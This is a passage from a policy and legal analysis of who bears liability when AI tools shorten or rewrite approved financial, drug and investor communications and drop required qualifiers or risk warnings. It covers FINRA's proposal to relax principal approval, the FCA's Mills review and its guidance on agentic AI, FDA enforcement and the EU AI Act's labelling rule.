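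Mills expects this regime to work well while people direct the software, and less well as they hand over more of the work. The report describes five roles for the human, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who only monitors what it does. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph is an operator. An advertiser who lets Google write and run headlines, and reads Google's report later, is close to an observer. With so little human involvement, it is harder to work out what "reasonable steps" would have been, particularly if the vendor has changed the model since the firm tested it.

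None of the firms that responded to Mills argued for a different accountability model, but many wanted to know how to comply with the existing one. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the rules to stay as they are, with some clarification. TheCityUK's *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body's submission, shows that clarification is difficult because some members wanted worked examples from the FCA, while others feared that examples would become rules.

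The American principal who approves a retail communication is in a similar position. FINRA can discipline a principal who approves misleading text. If someone changes the text afterwards, the case would probably be about whether supervision was reasonable. A supervisor generally has a defence if the firm had procedures that should have caught the problem, and the supervisor followed them and had no reason to think others weren't following them. Procedures that cover only the first draft look weak when staff can produce a new version in seconds.

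Drug executives face a harsher rule. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a misdemeanour because the company sold a misbranded drug, even if the manager didn't know about it. The Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in United States v. Park (1975), when it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. A manager who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

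Prosecutors have applied the doctrine to promotional claims. In 2007, three executives of the company that sold the opioid OxyContin pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding after its staff had promoted the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. The executives paid $34.5 million between them, without admitting that they had known about the false claims. In theory, an executive who let a model rewrite drug copy without review could be convicted if the model dropped a warning. Prosecutors seem unlikely to pursue a single careless email, and the FDA's letters rarely lead to criminal charges.

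### Who makes a statement to investors

In securities fraud law, liability for a misleading statement can depend on who "made" it. In Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders (2011), an investment adviser had helped prepare prospectuses for mutual funds that were legally separate from it. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that investors couldn't sue the adviser under the misstatement part of Rule 10b-5, because the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether and how to communicate it. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011) notes that this excludes anyone who merely prepares or publishes a statement on another's behalf.

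The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter, an analogy discussed in Day Pitney's *Supreme Court Limits Primary Liability Under Rule 10(b)(5)* (2011). The person who delivers a speech controls its content and takes the credit or blame, even if someone else drafted it. A language model that drafts a results announcement is in the speechwriter's position, so the company that issues the announcement is the maker of the statement.

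Suppose an investor relations employee asks a model to turn pair (c) into a social media post, the model returns "Our practices comply with privacy law," and the employee posts it without the company's approval. If the post appears under the company's name, the company is probably still the maker. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Limits 10b5 Liability to Companies and Company Officials*, the Court regarded attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement. The company could reply that the employee had no authority to choose the words, but that is hard to argue about someone whose job is to post on its behalf.

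The employee could also be liable for spreading the statement. In Lorenzo v. SEC (2019), an investment banker named Francis Lorenzo emailed prospective investors that a waste-to-energy company had $10 million in "confirmed assets". The company had already acknowledged that its assets were worth less than $400,000. Lorenzo's boss had written the emails, so Lorenzo wasn't the maker of the statements under Janus. The Supreme Court still held him liable under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices.

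Lorenzo had sent the emails with intent to defraud, signed them as a vice president and invited questions. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Lorenzo v. SEC* emphasises these facts as limits on the ruling, and the Court suggested that a mailroom clerk usually wouldn't be liable. An employee who posts the shortened privacy sentence without noticing the change is much more like the clerk. One who notices the change, knows that a regulator disagrees with it and posts the sentence because it sounds better risks liability, even though a machine wrote it.

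Sullivan & Cromwell also point out that Lorenzo may not cover someone who knowingly helps draft another person's false statement, because the Court focused on spreading such statements. An AI vendor is even further from liability, because it doesn't know what the company's lawyers think about privacy law, and private investors can't sue a third party merely for assisting a fraud, though the SEC can if the third party acted knowingly or recklessly.

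If no human noticed the edit, investors would probably argue that the company was reckless to publish unchecked AI text. That argument should get stronger as evidence of dropped qualifiers accumulates, because a company that knows its tool removes "we believe" can't easily claim that it didn't expect the tool to do so again.

### Agencies, vendors and their contracts

In the United States, an advertising agency shares liability with its client if it took an active part in creating a deceptive advertisement and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. The agency can't rely on the client's assurance alone that evidence supports the claim. If the client supplies "may reduce joint stiffness" and the agency's model returns "reduces joint stiffness", the agency has both versions and should notice the missing "may". Britain's CAP Code holds marketers primarily responsible but also places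 obligations on agencies and publishers.

In drug promotion, the FDA usually acts against the company that sells the drug. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists ten untitled letters from the second quarter of 2026, all addressed to drug companies. An outside agency may well have written some of that material, but the FDA left the companies and their suppliers to settle any argument about who should pay.

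In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing company, of giving people the means to deceive, because one feature could turn a few words into a detailed customer review containing facts the user had never supplied. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the settlement because it concluded that the complaint hadn't described a violation. Given that decision, the FTC is very unlikely to pursue a tool that sometimes drops a qualifier when shortening text.

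A vendor is responsible for its own advertising. The FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", over its failure to test whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. A vendor that promises to keep every disclosure intact needs evidence that it can, and a customer who relied on the promise may have a claim for breach of contract.

Companies can agree by contract who bears the cost, but their agreement doesn't bind the regulator. In the Purolea letter, the FDA stated that manufacturers are responsible for their drugs regardless of their agreements with contractors, whom it regards as extensions of the manufacturer. A promotional firm would be unwise to expect a more lenient rule. If an AI vendor agrees to reimburse a client for a misleading advertisement, the FTC or the FDA can still act against the client.

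Most clients won't get that promise anyway. Large AI vendors commonly offer to cover copyright claims over their models' output, but their terms leave customers to check its accuracy. TheCityUK complains that financial firms have limited leverage over major technology providers and know less about the products than the providers do. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) recommends reviewing contracts with third-party AI applications now. The most valuable may be practical terms like notice before the vendor changes the model and a saved copy of every version it produces. With those records, a firm can at least find out which customers received the text without the warning.

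### Advertising platforms that write the text

Platforms that generate advertisements try to leave responsibility with the advertiser. Google's advertising terms treat its text-generating features as optional and make a customer who uses them solely responsible for the resulting advertisements. Text generation comes switched on with the AI Max package, however, so an advertiser who doesn't want it has to switch it off.

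Advertisers have other controls too. Google's standard search advertisements combine headlines and descriptions automatically, but an advertiser can pin a required disclaimer to a position that always appears. Google also lets advertisers ban particular words and kinds of message from generated text. This can exclude a word like "guaranteed" from a headline, but it is poorly suited to preserving a qualifier such as "if you make no withdrawals". Meta lets advertisers turn off its text changes for individual advertisements, so a firm with hundreds of campaigns has many settings to check.

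Regulators are unlikely to accept limited space or automation as an excuse. In 2009, the FDA sent letters to 14 drug companies over short sponsored links in search results that named drugs and their benefits without the risks. Some in the industry had assumed that a link to the risk information was enough. Those companies had chosen the wording themselves, and giving up some of that control to a platform is no better a defence.

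Whether the platform is also liable depends partly on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for information somebody else provides. The protection doesn't cover content the website helped develop. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a federal appeals court gave an example very close to a dropped qualifier. A website that trims a user's message for length normally keeps its immunity, but it loses that immunity if it removes the "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because it has then contributed to the libel.

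By that reasoning, a platform that cuts "in women over 65" from a lawful advertisement created the unlawful part itself. The platform's best reply is that the court was describing an editor who removes the word on purpose. It could also argue that the advertiser accepted the feature and could have deleted the line. In 2024, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest over scam advertisements on Facebook, partly because Forrest alleged that Meta's tools had helped determine what the advertisements looked like.

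European law makes a similar distinction. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose its protection as a neutral host if it helps sellers to optimise the presentation of their offers. Writing the offer seems more active than optimising its presentation. In Britain, the financial promotion rules exempt a "mere conduit", such as an ordinary email provider, but only if someone else devised the whole of the content and the service doesn't select or modify it. A service that rewrites a fund promotion before showing it to the customer arguably doesn't qualify, because it has modified the content.

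### Summaries the firm never asked for

Search engines and inboxes summarise promotions without the sender asking them to. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results, combine material from several pages into a new answer. An inbox summary condenses a single message into a line or two. In either case, the software selects what seems most important, and a risk warning that looks the same in thousands of messages is an obvious thing to leave out.

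Firms have little control over this. A website owner can mark all or part of a page to keep its text out of Google's AI Overviews, but this also removes the text from normal search previews. The setting can't make Google include a warning with the claim it qualifies. For email and phone notifications, the recipient, not the sender, can generally turn summaries off.

American financial regulators already hold a firm responsible for other people's content if the firm was involved in preparing it (entanglement) or endorsed it afterwards (adoption). A broker-dealer that switches on a platform's headline generator is probably entangled with the headlines. If Gmail summarises the broker-dealer's newsletter, the firm probably isn't entangled with the summary. But if the firm then posts a screenshot of the summary, it has adopted it and is responsible for any missing qualifiers.

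Putting a qualifier in the same sentence as the claim might help preserve it in a summary that keeps only one sentence. But a regulator probably wouldn't hold a firm responsible just for not writing its emails to suit Gmail's software.

Early court rulings on AI-generated statements mostly concern defamation. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host while summarising a lawsuit for a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that answers could be wrong and the journalist didn't believe the accusation. A general warning like that would do little to protect an advertiser.

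German courts have considered similar disputes. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok wrongly stated that a campaign group was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. The same month, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint from a doctors' association about a Google AI Overview on penis enlargement surgery. The court found the overview wasn't false when read as a whole, but accepted that a false one could breach competition law.

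All three cases were about false statements. A summary that reads "The fund returned 48%" is true, so a claimant would have to show that the AI company had a duty to include the warning. Such a duty is much easier to show against a regulated firm than against an email provider.

### Where the liability should sit

The case for holding the firm liable is that it has the evidence and knows which words matter. Google can't tell that 60 people took part in a trial unless that number is on the landing page, and it doesn't know what the firm's lawyers said about "contributes to". The firm also profits from the sale. If it could escape liability by using a tool, firms would have a reason to buy the least reliable one available. Holding the firm liable also gives a customer such as Moffatt one obvious company to claim against, without having to investigate its suppliers.

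The argument for holding the platform accountable is that it is better placed to fix the problem. A platform that made its system preserve risk warnings could improve millions of advertisements at once, while each advertiser can only inspect its own. The platform also decides how to select the lines, and it may earn more when people click. A small business that leaves a default setting on has little influence over any of this. However, a platform liable for every lost qualifier might refuse regulated advertisements or add so many warnings that nobody reads them.

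Holding both the advertiser and the platform liable makes the most sense for generated advertisements, since the advertiser accepted the feature and the platform wrote the words. The usual objection is that each will rely on the other to check. That can happen, but it already does when the platform's terms leave all the checking to an advertiser who sees the text only after it runs. For unrequested summaries, the argument for holding the firm liable mostly fails, because the firm didn't choose the tool, can't inspect the result and may have done everything the rules ask.

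### Outside the financial regulator's remit

Financial regulators mostly can't hold the AI company responsible in that situation. The FCA regulates a list of activities set by HM Treasury, such as giving advice or arranging investments. Mills warns that general-purpose AI tools can shape what people buy without clearly carrying out any of these activities. Lewis Silkin's *FCA Perimeter Report 2026 key takeaways* (2026) reports that the FCA's annual review of its remit also focused heavily on AI-driven business models.

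TheCityUK goes further, arguing that chatbots already produce material that works as a financial promotion but omits the required risk warnings. It wants "same service, same regulation", meaning similar rules for anyone who provides a similar service. Either stricter rules for chatbots or looser rules for banks would satisfy that principle. The submission is based on interviews and written comments from member firms, and it doesn't test how often warnings disappear. Those firms compete with AI companies for customers, and they also want fewer warnings and pop-ups in their own apps.

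A chatbot's answer also counts as a promotion only if it is an invitation or inducement to invest, and a neutral explanation of a fund isn't one. If the AI company earns a commission when the user buys, the answer looks much more like an inducement. Mills expects referral deals and paid placement to develop, possibly before regulators have adapted.

Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* disputes the FCA's position that people who use general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice. Advice and promotion are separate legal tests, so even if the FCA is right about advice, it could still have to decide whether some answers are promotions. Mills recommended that the FCA finish a review of these boundaries within three to six months of July 2026, and Skadden note that the review would cover how the promotion rules apply in AI conversations. Mills also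 suggests that, in the longer term, the FCA should seek the direct powers under consumer protection law that the Competition and Markets Authority already has.

TheCityUK also suggests that firms present compulsory information in a form that AI agents can pass on. The FCA might do the same with parts of its register and its consumer warnings. This could help without a change in the law, though an AI company would still have to choose to display the information.

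The United States has a similar gap. FINRA's rules bind its member firms, and the advertising provisions of the drug law apply to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor. The FTC can act against almost any business that deceives consumers, so it could in principle pursue a company whose summaries mislead people, but after the reversal over Rytr, it doesn't look likely to do so soon.

### One missing warning in two countries

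Suppose a promoter gets approval for the full text of pair (b), with the dates and both warnings. Three days later, an employee asks a language model for a version that fits a phone notification, gets "The fund returned 48%" and sends it to 20,000 people without showing it to anyone first. In the British version of this case, the promoter is an unauthorised marketing company and an authorised firm approved the original. In the US version, the promoter is a broker-dealer, the fund is a mutual fund and a principal approved the original.

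| Who | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Probably communicated an unapproved promotion, which can be a crime | Broke FINRA's rules on content and approval |
| Approver | Probably not liable for a version it never saw, but must act once it learns of it | The principal is liable mainly if supervision was inadequate |
| Employee | An unlikely target if the mistake was honest | FINRA can discipline them for using unapproved text, but fraud needs intent or recklessness |
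| Senior people | Directors can share the company's guilt if they agreed to the offence or it resulted from their neglect | Supervisors answer for unreasonable procedures |
| AI vendor | Probably answers only to its customer, under the contract | Probably the same |

The British promoter has two possible defences to the criminal charge. It can show that it reasonably believed an authorised firm had approved the content, or that it took all reasonable precautions. The first is hard to establish when the approved version had two warnings and the notification had none. A written ban on editing approved text, or software that blocked unapproved messages, would support the second.

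An authorised promoter wouldn't face the criminal charge, but it would still have broken the FCA's content rules. The senior manager responsible for marketing would have to explain what steps they had taken.

British investors who bought because of the unlawful notification can generally get their money back, with compensation, unless a court decides it would be fair to let the sale stand. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. American investors would struggle to prove fraud, but a seller that used a misleading advertisement for mutual fund shares can owe buyers a refund unless it proves it took reasonable care. A seller that sent a model's text to 20,000 people without reading it would find that hard to prove.

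The result changes if the employee sent the full approved text and the customer's phone shortened it to "The fund returned 48%" in a notification. The promoter, the approver and the principal would all have followed the rules. An investor who relied on the notification would have to argue that the phone's maker had communicated a promotion or deceived a consumer, and the maker would answer that the full message, with both warnings, was one tap away.

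## What regulators say about AI-written communications

Regulators mostly apply the same rules to AI-written text as to any other text, and leave firms to work out how to check it. FINRA has gone furthest. In July 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve most retail communications before use. The FCA has published examples of good and poor practice. The FDA had issued no guidance on AI in drug promotion as of March 2026, and the EU requires a label on some AI-written text unless a person has reviewed it. Very little of this covers text that a model edits after someone has approved it.

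### FINRA's position up to 2025

In 2024, FINRA added two answers about AI to its advertising FAQ. In one, it confirmed that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or a machine generated them. In the other, it explained that a chatbot's messages can be retail communications, institutional communications (which go only to institutional investors) or correspondence (written messages to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days), depending on who receives them.

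FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Regulatory Notice 24-09, June 2024) created no new requirements but made clear that the rules cover other companies' technology, "including through embedded features in existing third-party products". A button in an email program that shortens a draft is one such feature. FINRA expects firms to evaluate generative AI tools before deploying them, but a software supplier can add a rewriting button in a routine update, and brokers may start using it before anyone in compliance knows about it.

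FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, said the top use of generative AI at its member firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them. It suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the outputs. With those records, a firm could at least trace when a qualifier disappeared. The report also warned about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, though a dropped qualifier usually isn't one.

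### Why approval before use is hard to apply

In Notice 26-14, FINRA accepts that principal approval can be difficult to apply to AI-generated text, partly because a firm has to know what kind of communication the text is. If a broker-dealer's chatbot explains a bond fund to one customer, the explanation is correspondence, which the firm can supervise without approving each message first. If the chatbot gives 26 retail customers the same explanation within 30 days, it is arguably a retail communication that needed approval before the first customer saw it. When the chatbot writes its first answer, the firm does not know how many other customers will receive it.

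The content matters too, because material that recommends and promotes nothing is exempt. Whether a chatbot's answer qualifies depends on what the model writes, which the firm can't know in advance. FINRA adds that the speed and volume of AI-generated communications make these problems worse.

The current rule has another weakness when emails are heavily personalised. If a model writes a different email for every 20 customers, no version reaches more than 25 people, and the firm could argue that all of them are correspondence. FINRA might answer that 500 nearly identical emails are one communication. But if the firm is right, it can avoid principal approval by producing more versions, which would also make mistakes harder to find.

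FINRA proposes to stop distinguishing between static social media posts, which need prior approval, and posts in interactive forums, which are exempt. The two have become hard to tell apart because a post that only its author can edit may still attract comments and shares in real time.

### What FINRA proposes instead

Under the proposal, each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. A firm that doesn't review everything beforehand would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether people follow them. It would also have to keep evidence of all this and show it to FINRA on request.

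FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, and firms can add others. The table applies the eight to the shortened fund promotion in pair (b), which a broker-dealer sends as a phone notification.

| Factor | "The fund returned 48%" |
|---|---|
| How complex the product is, and how well the firm or broker knows it | Fairly low risk for an ordinary mutual fund |
| The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the text, including paid contributors and endorsers | A model wrote it, so the firm may consider the people who supervise or check the tool |
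| Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services | It promotes the fund |
| Whether the product comes from an affiliate or another third party | Yes, if another company runs the fund |
| Whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person | Only if the firm personalised it |
| Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons | It contains little else |
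| The medium and method of distribution | A very short format that can reach thousands of people at once |
| Past problems with the firm's or broker's communications | Depends on the firm |

Most firms that applied these factors honestly would keep requiring prior approval for this notification. The danger is that firms will instead apply the factors to the original promotion, which a principal has already approved, and treat the notification as a copy of it. None of the eight factors is whether a text is an edited version of an approved one.

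A firm could also misclassify a text because a model changed its content. Suppose the firm treats general articles about saving as low risk and publishes them without prior approval. An employee asks a model to make one more engaging, and it adds last year's return on the firm's own fund. The article now promotes a product and quotes performance, but the firm's procedures still list it as educational.

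The content standards would stay the same, and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them. A qualified principal would still have to approve research reports for retail investors before use, as well as any communication that a firm files with FINRA. Firms could still approve everything in advance if they found that cheaper or more suitable.

In the notice, FINRA also asks what makes it hard to supervise and record "ephemeral" messages that software generates without human involvement, such as account balances, price alerts and order confirmations. It describes these messages as primarily factual. If FINRA ever relaxes the rules for them, it will need to define them carefully, because a performance claim such as "The fund returned 48%" is also factual.

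### What the filing data show

FINRA supports the proposal with data on communications that firms had to file with it between 2023 and 2025. Its staff reviewed every one.

| Type of filing | Number | Not fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filed before first use by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Filed before first use because they had certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
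| All filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

The first and last rows show a higher failure rate for texts filed before use than for those filed after use (24% against 10%) because of new firms, which must file anything they distribute widely. First-year filings account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 failures among the 4,501 texts filed before use. Only about 6% of the other 3,206 failed, which is lower than the rate for texts filed after use.

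This also weakens one of FINRA's arguments for letting firms file fund rankings and comparisons within 10 business days after first use. FINRA calls them relatively low risk, partly because their 13% failure rate is lower than 24%. A fairer comparison is with the filings they would join, which are other filings about investment companies such as mutual funds. About 10% of those failed, so the rankings and comparisons did slightly worse.

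None of these groups is a random sample of broker-dealers' communications. The rules require filing for particular firms and products, and FINRA left voluntary filings out of its figures. A few firms also dominate the data. The 593 firms that filed averaged 299 filings each, but half filed eight or fewer. Only 45% of the firms that joined during the period filed anything as new members, and those that did may differ from the rest. The writers also knew FINRA would read these texts, which may have made them more careful.

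FINRA labels any filing that isn't fully compliant "noncompliant," even if the fault is technical, so the 69% figure for new firms doesn't mean that 69% of their communications misled anyone. The figures also don't separate missing qualifiers from other faults, or AI-written texts from human-written ones.

The biggest limitation of these filings as evidence on the proposal is that a principal must approve every communication before the firm files it. If firms followed that rule, all the noncompliant texts had passed the check that FINRA wants to make optional. Approval may not be very effective, or principals may have already removed hundreds of thousands of worse sentences. To find out, FINRA would need comparable data on texts that skipped approval, which these filings can't provide.

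### The arguments for and against

Robinhood, Fidelity and SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, were among those that wrote to FINRA about Rule 2210 during its broader consultations in 2025. FINRA reports that commenters and others found mandatory approval by a principal "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications. Requiring a person to approve a message removes much of the benefit of software that can check it in a second.

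FINRA argues that principals have limited time and should spend it on the riskiest texts. Someone approving hundreds of nearly identical messages will probably stop reading them properly. FINRA expects firms that produce a lot of material to save the most, while small firms may struggle with the initial cost of writing procedures. It also thinks that cheaper review could lead firms to publish more informative marketing.

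The main argument against the proposal is that FINRA would replace a clear duty with one that is harder to enforce. At present, an examiner can simply check whether the firm has the principal's approval. Under the proposal, the examiner would have to show that the firm's procedures were unreasonable or that the firm didn't follow them. Firms would also decide which of their texts count as low risk, even though they profit from publishing quickly.

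FINRA based the new standard on the one for communications to institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers. These investors employ analysts who are likely to ask which period a 48% return covers. A retail customer who sees the figure on a phone may not ask, so supervision that works for institutions could fail for the public.

FINRA acknowledges that the change "may reduce oversight of some communications", but it doesn't expect any material loss of investor protection because the content standards would remain. That is similar to its argument for removing the specific conditions on projections. PIABA, the investors' lawyers, had objected partly by citing FINRA's explicit requirement of a reasonable basis for recommendations, which Notice 26-14 would now delete from the rule on retail communications. Firms would instead rely on the general standards and a ban on presenting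 past recommendations unfairly. (The SEC's separate rules on recommendations to retail customers would still apply.)

As a partial safeguard, new firms must currently file widely distributed material at least 10 days before use during their first year of membership. But about 60% of those that filed waited at least 91 business days before their first filing, which used up part of the year. FINRA would instead start the year with the first filing. Given the 69% failure rate, this seems like a clear improvement.

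Filing after use gives less protection against a short campaign. A firm has 10 business days to file, and FINRA's staff took another 15 on average to respond in 2025, down from 38 in 2023. A misleading advertisement could therefore run for about five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA, and an AI system might have replaced it several times by then.

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026. To change Rule 2210, FINRA has to file a proposed rule with the SEC, which then publishes it for another round of comments. The exception for projections took about eight months from filing to approval. Firms must keep following the existing approval rule until the SEC approves a new one and it takes effect.

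### Five faulty messages out of 500

In a hypothetical case, a broker-dealer asks a model to write 500 versions of a fund promotion and plans to send each to 200 customers. Five versions have lost the dates or a risk warning, so faulty messages would go to 1,000 people. The firm's procedures let it check a random 50 versions before sending all 500.

The chance that the first faulty version is outside the sample is 450 out of 500. If it is, the chance for the second is 449 out of 499, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives about 0.59, so the check misses all five faulty versions about 59% of the time, even if the reviewer overlooks nothing. The chance that all five are in the sample is about 1 in 120,000. The firm would have to check 225 versions to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty version.

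Mandatory approval would mean reading all 500 versions, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. A tired principal might catch only four out of five faults, but would still find four of the faulty versions on average, compared with 0.4 for someone equally tired who read 50 versions.

Random checks work much better if the model keeps making the same mistake. If it had dropped the risk warning from 100 of the 500 versions, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include some of them, and the firm could stop the campaign. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a tool often deletes warnings, but it is poorly suited to finding a few bad messages.

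The firm could have ordinary software flag every version that lacks the dates or the approved warning and send those to a principal, instead of choosing versions to review at random. It could also lock the sentence containing the return, the dates and the warning, and let the model write only the greeting. Notice 26-14 would allow either method but wouldn't require them. Much of the disagreement is about whether firms would use such methods or only check 50 versions.

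### The FCA's examples

British firms have also asked how existing rules apply to AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and AI Lab projects.

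The collection covers three areas, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026): the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm expects the FCA to look harder at how companies use AI, and recommends that they compare each use with the examples and be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

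The examples add no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Among other topics, they cover testing results across different groups of customers. For a firm that uses a model to simplify loan offers, this could mean checking that older customers and those with poor English understand the new version as well as everyone else. An average comprehension score could hide the fact that one group had missed the condition on the interest rate.

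The FCA has no plans to ask for new legislation on AI, as its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, stressed in an interview for Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the regulator is incorporating six of the Mills review's seven recommendations into its existing work.

On the day the FCA published the examples, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, also called on AI companies to provide "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when general-purpose AI tools generate financial information or advice. She set no deadline, and the FCA has no direct power over tools outside its remit.

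Customers need to know more about general-purpose AI tools that advise on investments, and a disclaimer could tell them that they would have no formal route for recourse. Only 40% knew this in a survey of 5,026 users of retail financial services that the FCA commissioned in April 2026.

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" would help much less with a missing qualifier. The answer itself needs to include the dates, because readers can't learn from the disclaimer that a fund took five years to earn its 48%. The FCA's own research found that investors often ignore the standard warning that capital is at risk, and people who see the same AI disclaimer under every answer may ignore that too.

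### When the customer's software reads the promotion

The FCA's second page, published on 24 November, covers AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as moving money as well as answer questions. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it, and should understand how much autonomy it has and what controls it needs "in real time". If a system writes and sends its own promotions, software that blocks any message without the required warning would be a real-time control, but a weekly report wouldn't.

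Financial promotions are also on the FCA's list of activities for which an AI provider may need authorisation. A company isn't exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider, though Albu notes that Parliament decides where the regulatory boundary lies. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an app that at first only presented information can cross that boundary later if its developer adds new functions.

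The FCA wants firms to prepare for customers who deal with them through an AI agent. Firms should work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. In separate guidance, the FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits they set.

Under either arrangement, a customer might not see the qualifiers. Suppose an agent reads a page about a crowdfunded share offer, including the compulsory warning, and asks its user, "Invest £500 in this company?" The user approves the transaction without learning that they could lose all of it. If the user had allowed the agent to spend up to £500 without asking, they might not even see the question. In both cases the firm displayed the right warning, but only the agent read it. Albu reports that the FCA plans an "Agentic Policy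 Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers, which would be a good place to discuss who has to pass the warning on.

### The FDA's silence, and its own use of AI

As of March 2026, the FDA had published no guidance on using AI to write or review drug promotion. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI instead covers the use of AI to produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The agency's April 2026 warning letter to Purolea concerned AI-written manufacturing documents.

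Drug companies therefore have to apply the ordinary rules, which don't settle whether 40 versions of an email that differ only in the greeting need 40 filings.

The FDA has said more about its own use of AI. When it announced its crackdown on drug advertising in September 2025, it said it was already using AI and other technology to find and review advertisements, but it didn't explain how the tools work or how often they are wrong. Drug promotion suits automated checking better than most advertising because the agency has an approved label for each drug and a steady supply of filed promotions to compare with it. Software could probably have found that Sanofi's emails about Beyfortus had shortened "RSV lower respiratory tract disease" to "RSV disease". It is harder to judge whether the full indication further down the page corrected the impression, which is what people disagreed about.

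No one outside the agency can tell how many of its recent letters began with an AI alert. But it will probably notice more small changes of wording than it did when staff had to find every advertisement themselves, and it may notice a phrase repeated in 40 emails that it would have missed in one leaflet.

FINRA is also exploring AI for its reviews of communications. A regulator's software can make the same mistakes as a company's. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary of a long brochure could pass an unlawful text if the summary adds a condition that the brochure left out.

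### Drug-industry codes

The British drug industry's code was written for human signatories, but it has a useful precedent for text that software assembles. A qualified person must certify promotional material in its final form. Under the code's notes, however, a website with changing content may have no single final form. Each piece of content must comply on its own, and the company must consider the context in which it could appear, but the company doesn't have to certify every possible combination.

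A company could follow the same approach with AI by certifying ten short messages, each with its own risk information, and letting a model choose which three to show a doctor. The precedent no longer helps if the model may also rewrite the messages to fit together better, because the doctor would then be reading sentences that nobody has certified.

### The EU's label for AI-written text

The EU's AI Act instead requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required organisations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. The maximum fine for breaking this rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

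The rule probably doesn't cover most advertisements. A slogan for joint capsules, for example, is meant to sell them and hardly informs the public on a matter of public interest. The rule is more likely to cover a drug company's announcement about a vaccine during an epidemic, and it might also cover a large bank's statement about its solvency. The Act doesn't define "public interest".

Even then, the organisation doesn't need a label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Texts that go through principal approval or MLR review should normally qualify. But if a press officer gets an announcement approved, asks a model to shorten it and posts the result unread, the company arguably has to label it, because nobody reviewed the AI's version. A broker-dealer that stops reviewing some texts under FINRA's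 proposal could also have to label them if it publishes them in Europe.

Readers who saw a label disclosing that AI helped write "Our practices comply with privacy law" still wouldn't know that the original began with "We believe". The Act also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a company might respond to the rule by having someone glance at each text.

Article 50 also requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it, with a few extra months for systems that were already on the market. This duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its "semantics", meaning what it conveys. EU law therefore distinguishes edits that change the meaning from edits that don't, but only to decide whether the provider must mark the output. A tool that counts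 as a standard editing assistant may be exempt even if it sometimes removes a qualifier such as "may".

### Edits after approval

Regulators largely agree that firms are responsible for what their AI systems produce. FINRA and the FCA include systems bought from vendors, and the FDA has taken the same view of manufacturers and their contractors. Britain's ASA applies its ordinary rules to AI-generated advertisements and has no blanket requirement to disclose that AI made them. FINRA and the FCA also want firms to understand and test their tools, and to keep monitoring them after launch.

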